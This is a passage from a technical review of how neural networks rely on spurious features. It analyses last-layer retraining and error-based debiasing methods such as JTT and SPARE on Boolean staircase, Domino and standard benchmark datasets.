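A network can keep this spurious margin and still answer every example correctly. It gives the core answer on minority examples once γ_c exceeds γ_s. If γ_s follows its best value, γ_c overtakes it at about 1.42 for λ = 0.9 and 2.64 for λ = 0.99. Removing the spurious margin changes the network's answers on minority examples before that point, but only its confidence afterwards. This fits Qiu and colleagues' observation that retraining helped most early in training.

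Natural images vary more, and some birds are harder to recognise than others. A waterbird with a weak core margin can be misclassified on land even if the network recognises most waterbirds well. Removing the spurious margin would correct that error, but it would also remove the background's help in classifying an unclear waterbird on water. This may be why worst-group accuracy rose and average accuracy fell in the benchmark results.

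The calculation explains less well why the feature fades at λ = 0.6. It predicts a much smaller margin there, but the margin falls by the same proportion, one half, at every λ. So something else must explain why the feature becomes harder to decode from the network at low λ but not at high λ.

### The balance of the retraining data

On balanced data (λ = 0.5), the best spurious margin is zero for any core margin, so using the spurious feature does not help the new last layer. More generally, the calculation implies that reliance on the spurious feature after retraining should depend on the λ of the retraining data, not that of the original training data.

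Hill, LaBonte and colleagues later tested something close to this prediction in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). They wanted to explain a 2023 finding by LaBonte, Muthukumar and a colleague that retraining could help even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training set. They first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, so a layer fitted to them might find a better boundary. But the networks showed no such collapse, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

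Hill and colleagues then varied the balance of the training and retraining sets separately, using between 5 and 100 minority examples for every 100 majority examples (λ from about 0.95 down to 0.5). Retraining gave significant gains only when the retraining set was better balanced than the training set. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was also close to that of a whole network trained on data with the same balance as the retraining set, which is consistent with the margin calculation.

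The match was closest on CivilComments and looser elsewhere. The average correlation between worst-group accuracy after ordinary training and after retraining was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but only 0.35 in one CelebA setting. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so equal groups are not always best.

These results also explain the earlier success with apparently unbalanced data. On Waterbirds, the held-out examples came from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the original networks were trained with a class-balancing method that lowered their worst-group accuracy, which left more room for improvement.

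The heavy ℓ1 penalty could explain why this differs from the finding of Qiu and colleagues that retraining on the original Boolean data helps, since Hill and colleagues retrained without any explicit penalty on the weights. They regard it as an open question how better-balanced data changes the weighting of core and spurious features. The margin calculation offers an answer only for an idealised network with two cleanly separated parts.

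### When the last layer has too little to work with

Retraining the last layer cannot recover information that earlier layers have discarded. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore fitted the new classifier to selected features from all layers. This significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

Image networks often classify by texture where people would use shape, and retraining the last layer also only partly corrects this. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer on versions of the images with the original textures removed. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained only on the altered images reached 81.4%.

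The optimiser also affects how much useful information the last layer receives. On Domino images with cars and trucks as the core task, *The Rich and the Simple* reports that retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 0.8% to 71.0% for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, and from 14.2% to 84.7% for networks trained with Adam.

### Training methods that retain less of the spurious feature

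The spurious feature does not always persist so strongly at high λ. On the Boolean data at λ = 0.9, networks trained with Adam had a decoded core correlation of 0.87 and a decoded spurious correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.51 and 0.78 for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent.

Part of this gap may exist because some networks had learned more than others. The networks trained with stochastic gradient descent had a test accuracy of 89.6%, about what they would get by copying the spurious feature, so they had probably not yet learned to use the core feature. But a decoded spurious correlation of 0.36 is still hard to reconcile with a spurious part that stays at its best margin throughout training.

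A high learning rate can destabilise the spurious subnetwork in another way. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* contrasts its assumptions with those of Qiu and colleagues, who assume that the spurious subnetwork remains stable at its best output while the core feature develops. The later paper assumes that the core subnetwork is stable and that large updates can disrupt the spurious one.

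In the proposed mechanism, large steps make the network's outputs grow quickly. The network becomes very confident in the spurious answer, so its mistakes on minority examples dominate the gradient. Suppose the spurious margin reaches 6 at λ = 0.9, well above the balance point of 2.2, before the network has learned the core feature. The minority group then has about 45 times as much influence on the gradient as the majority group. The resulting update can be large enough to reset the spurious neurons.

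The evidence on individual neurons comes from a ResNet-18 trained on coloured digits at λ = 0.975, with colour as the spurious feature. At a learning rate of 0.1, nearly all neurons that responded more to the digit than to the colour after about ten steps still did so at the end of training. Neurons that responded more to the colour at that point often changed.

Qiu and colleagues did not repeat this neuron test on parities, but they did measure accuracy on parity data with λ = 0.9. As the learning rate rose from 0.01 to 0.75, accuracy on balanced data improved from about 55% to 86%. Their default learning rate in the Boolean experiments was 0.0001, a hundredth of the lowest rate in that range. Their finding that spurious neurons persist may therefore hold only at small learning rates.

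## When methods that rely on early mistakes fail

Retraining the last layer on balanced data requires someone to have noticed the spurious feature and labelled some examples for it. Other methods try to find the minority examples without such labels, by looking at what a network gets wrong early in training. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a widely used version (JTT) with four steps:

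1. Train a first network in the ordinary way, but stop after a set number of epochs.
2. Collect all the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set.
3. Build a new training set in which each example from the error set appears several times and every other example once.
4. Train a second network on the new set.

The first network has to stop training early because a network that trains long enough can fit all its training data, which would leave the error set empty.

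JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, with smaller gains on MultiNLI and CivilComments. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These images made up 19.1% of the error set but 1.2% of the training data.

JTT needs no group labels for the training data, but Liu and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose the stopping time, the extra weight and other settings. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both lower than with ordinary training. On Waterbirds, a labelled set of only 119 images was enough. Worst-group accuracy on that dataset was high when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs, but it fell with much shorter or longer training.

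*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) introduces SPARE, a method that uses the network's outputs instead of its errors. SPARE trains a network briefly, for one or two epochs on most benchmarks, and then groups the examples in each class into clusters with similar outputs. It then trains on batches that draw more often from small clusters than from large ones. A minority example can therefore receive more weight even if the network classifies it correctly. SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA.

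Both methods work best when the early network has learned the spurious feature and little else. Its errors and outputs then depend mainly on whether the spurious feature agrees with the label.

### Why staircases have no clear spurious phase

Parities meet this condition well. When the spurious parity has degree 4 and the core parity has degree 10, the network learns the spurious one long before the core one. Between those two points in training, it misclassifies exactly the minority group.

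Staircases are different because each has an easy first term, a single input that is correlated with the label from the start. Qiu and colleagues don't calculate how strong these correlations are, but their formulas can be used to do so. One example is a spurious staircase of degree 9 and a core staircase of degree 13, at λ = 0.9. Both features are balanced because odd degrees avoid ties.

Because the sign of a staircase is a majority vote, the correlation between one term and the result is the probability that the other terms tie, so that this term decides the vote. With 9 terms, the other 8 tie in 70 of 256 cases. With 13 terms, the other 12 tie in 924 of 4,096 cases. For the spurious staircase, the correlation with the label is smaller by a factor of 2λ - 1 = 0.8:

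First spurious term: 0.8 × 70/256 = 0.219

First core term: 924/4,096 = 0.226

The core feature's first term is therefore slightly more useful than the spurious feature's, even though the core staircase is harder as a whole. For degrees 10 and 14, which the paper tests, ties complicate the calculation, but the average product of each first term and the label is again similar (about 0.18 and 0.20). With such similar first terms, the network is unlikely to learn one feature before starting on the other.

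As a rough example, suppose an early network has learned only the two first terms at degrees 9 and 13, gives them equal weight and guesses when they disagree. Among 10,000 training examples, it misclassifies about 3,380 of the 9,000 majority examples and 510 of the 1,000 minority examples. Minority examples then make up only 13% of the error set, compared with 10% of the training data.

Clustering the outputs would not help much. They would fall into three levels, depending on how many of the two first terms match the label. Even where neither term matches, only about 16% of examples would belong to the minority group.

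### Scoring the inferred minority group

Qiu and colleagues measure how well a method finds the minority group by comparing the set of examples it selects with the true minority group. The Jaccard score is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. The containment score is the number in both sets divided by the number the method selected.

Suppose a dataset has 100 minority examples and a method selects 200 examples, 80 of which belong to the minority. The Jaccard score is 80/220, or 0.36, because the two sets together contain 220 different examples. The containment score is 80/200, or 0.40. Selecting examples at random would give a containment score equal to the minority's share of the data.

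A low Jaccard score doesn't always mean that the method will fail. Liu and colleagues used an error set for Waterbirds that worked well, although the group shares they report imply a score of only about 0.3. More than half of the set were waterbirds on water, which belong to the majority group. These images were useful because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training data. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. The scores therefore need to be read together with the second network's accuracy.

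### Tests on harder data

Qiu and colleagues built two datasets in which the spurious feature is closer in difficulty to the core feature. The hard staircase set has a spurious degree of 10, a core degree of 14, 60,000 examples and λ = 0.9. In the hard Domino set, one half of each image shows a cat or a dog, which is the core feature, and the other half shows a truck or a car, which is the spurious feature, with λ = 0.95.

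Qiu and colleagues paused the first network after every epoch and scored the group that each method inferred. On parities, JTT and SPARE both identified the minority group. On the two hard sets, the best Jaccard score stayed below 0.5 throughout training. They then upweighted the best group that any of the early networks produced and trained again. Worst-group accuracy was 42% on the staircase and 53% on Domino, which they report as no improvement.

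They also compared JTT and SPARE with two methods that rank examples. One selects the examples with the highest loss, and the other selects those on which the early network disagrees most with a later one. The table gives the core correlation at the end of training:

| Training method | Hard staircase | Hard Domino |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on balanced data | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary training on the correlated data | 0.56 | 0.375 |
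| Upweighting the highest losses | -0.31 | -0.22 |
| Upweighting the largest disagreements | 0.28 | 0 |
| JTT | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| SPARE | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced data | 0.62 | 0.55 |

All four debiasing methods did worse than ordinary training on the same data. On the staircase, JTT lowered the average accuracy over the two groups from 78% to 64%. Upweighting the highest losses lowered it to about 35%, well below chance.

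The earlier example suggests how upweighting errors can do this much damage. If the first network has partly learned the core feature, many of its errors are examples on which the first core term is misleading. In the example, that term has the opposite sign to the label in about 69% of the error set, compared with 39% of all the data. Tripling the weight of each error would be enough to make that term negatively correlated with the label, so the second network would start by learning the core feature backwards.

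The comparison with last-layer retraining is uneven because retraining used balanced data that the other methods lacked. Retraining also recovered only about 30% of the performance lost to the correlation on the staircase task and 54% on Domino. Balanced training reached only 0.76 and 0.70, so both core tasks were difficult even without a spurious correlation.

Qiu and colleagues designed both datasets to expose this weakness, so the results show that the methods can fail badly but not how often they would fail in practice. The results on the hard Domino set do show that the problem is not limited to Boolean data.

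### When early separation does work

Yang and colleagues have a proof that the groups separate early, which seems to contradict these results. It applies to data of a particular form. Each example is the sum of a core vector, a spurious vector and random noise, and every example in a class has the same core vector. Early in training, a wide two-layer network behaves almost like a linear model, and each feature's contribution to the output grows steadily. If the classes are equally large, the contributions of the two features are in this ratio:

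spurious : core = (2λ - 1) · ‖v_s‖² : ‖v_c‖²

Here the vector lengths ‖v_s‖ and ‖v_c‖ represent the strengths of the spurious and core features. The core feature's contribution is the same for every example in a class, so differences within the class come only from the spurious feature and the noise. Majority and minority examples therefore separate if the majority group is much larger and the spurious feature is strong compared with the noise, even if it is no stronger than the core feature.

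This result is consistent with the failure on staircases. The first core term differs between examples with the same label, so it spreads out the outputs within a class about as much as the first spurious term does. Parities don't fit the proof either, because a linear model cannot learn anything from them. SPARE works on parities because the network later goes through a long phase in which it has learned only the spurious parity.

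A newer theorem gives a condition closer to what JTT needs. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyse very wide networks using the neural tangent kernel. They write β_s and β_c for the strengths of the spurious and core features and assume:

β_s · (2λ - 1) > β_c

Under this condition, the expected margin is initially positive on majority examples and negative on minority ones. The spurious feature must be at least 1.25 times as strong as the core feature at λ = 0.9, and at least five times as strong at λ = 0.6. If the condition fails, the network can favour the right answer on minority examples from the start, so its errors no longer identify them.

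The theorem covers only an unspecified initial period, and its basic version treats each feature as equally strong in every example. A staircase's first term, however, agrees with the label in some examples and disagrees in others. In the example with degrees 9 and 13, a linear model's average margin would still be slightly negative on minority examples. But the two groups' averages would differ by much less than margins vary within each group, so the errors would still be a poor guide to group membership.

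Fazla and Hashemi cite "Complexity Matters" as evidence that networks learn spurious features first. Its parity experiments support this, but its staircase experiments show that networks do not always learn them first.

The method they propose deliberately strengthens the early bias. After each epoch, it gives more weight to the examples that the first network finds easiest, so that this network concentrates on the spurious feature. It then trains a second network to learn what the first missed, and uses the losses of both to choose a small training set. Ordinary training on the chosen 10% of Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for class-balanced training on all the data. The method used no group labels for training or validation. But on data like the hard staircase, the same weighting could also strengthen the core feature, because the easiest examples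 would be those on which the first terms of both features match the label.

### Doubts about the standard benchmarks

Qiu and colleagues argue that the benchmarks used to develop these methods favour them. In Waterbirds, coloured digits and the usual Domino images, the spurious feature is much easier than the core feature, so networks rely on it early in training, as the methods require. The widespread use of pretrained networks makes the results even harder to interpret.

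All the methods that Qiu and colleagues tested were poor at identifying the minority groups in CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In the two text datasets, the core and spurious features are also hard to separate. For example, removing a negation word from a MultiNLI sentence changes its meaning and may change the correct label. Some labels are ambiguous even to human annotators, whereas the Boolean framework requires the text to determine every label completely.

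JTT still improved worst-group accuracy on both text datasets, so it may help for reasons other than finding the minority group, such as class balance. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier findings that balancing the classes can match more elaborate debiasing methods on real data, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing does about as well as group distributionally robust optimisation on CivilComments.

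Early separation can also occur in natural images. Yang and colleagues applied SPARE to Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes with no previously known spurious correlation. After eight epochs, the clusters showed that a network trained from random weights associated green leaves with insects, which led it to mistake frogs for insects. Training with SPARE raised accuracy on the minority group of frog images from 80.8% to 92.3%, and on the minority group of insect images from 91.7% to 92.9%. JTT reached the same accuracy on the frog group but lowered accuracy on the insect group to 75.0%.

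Some recent methods do not rely on the order in which a network learns features. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) uses the observation that examples affected by a spurious feature tend to be more spread out in the network's feature space, and it does not assume that simpler features are the spurious ones. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) looks for possible biases in several representations of the same examples, then tests each candidate on the frozen features of the network it aims to correct. Like last-layer retraining, it works only if those features contain enough core information.
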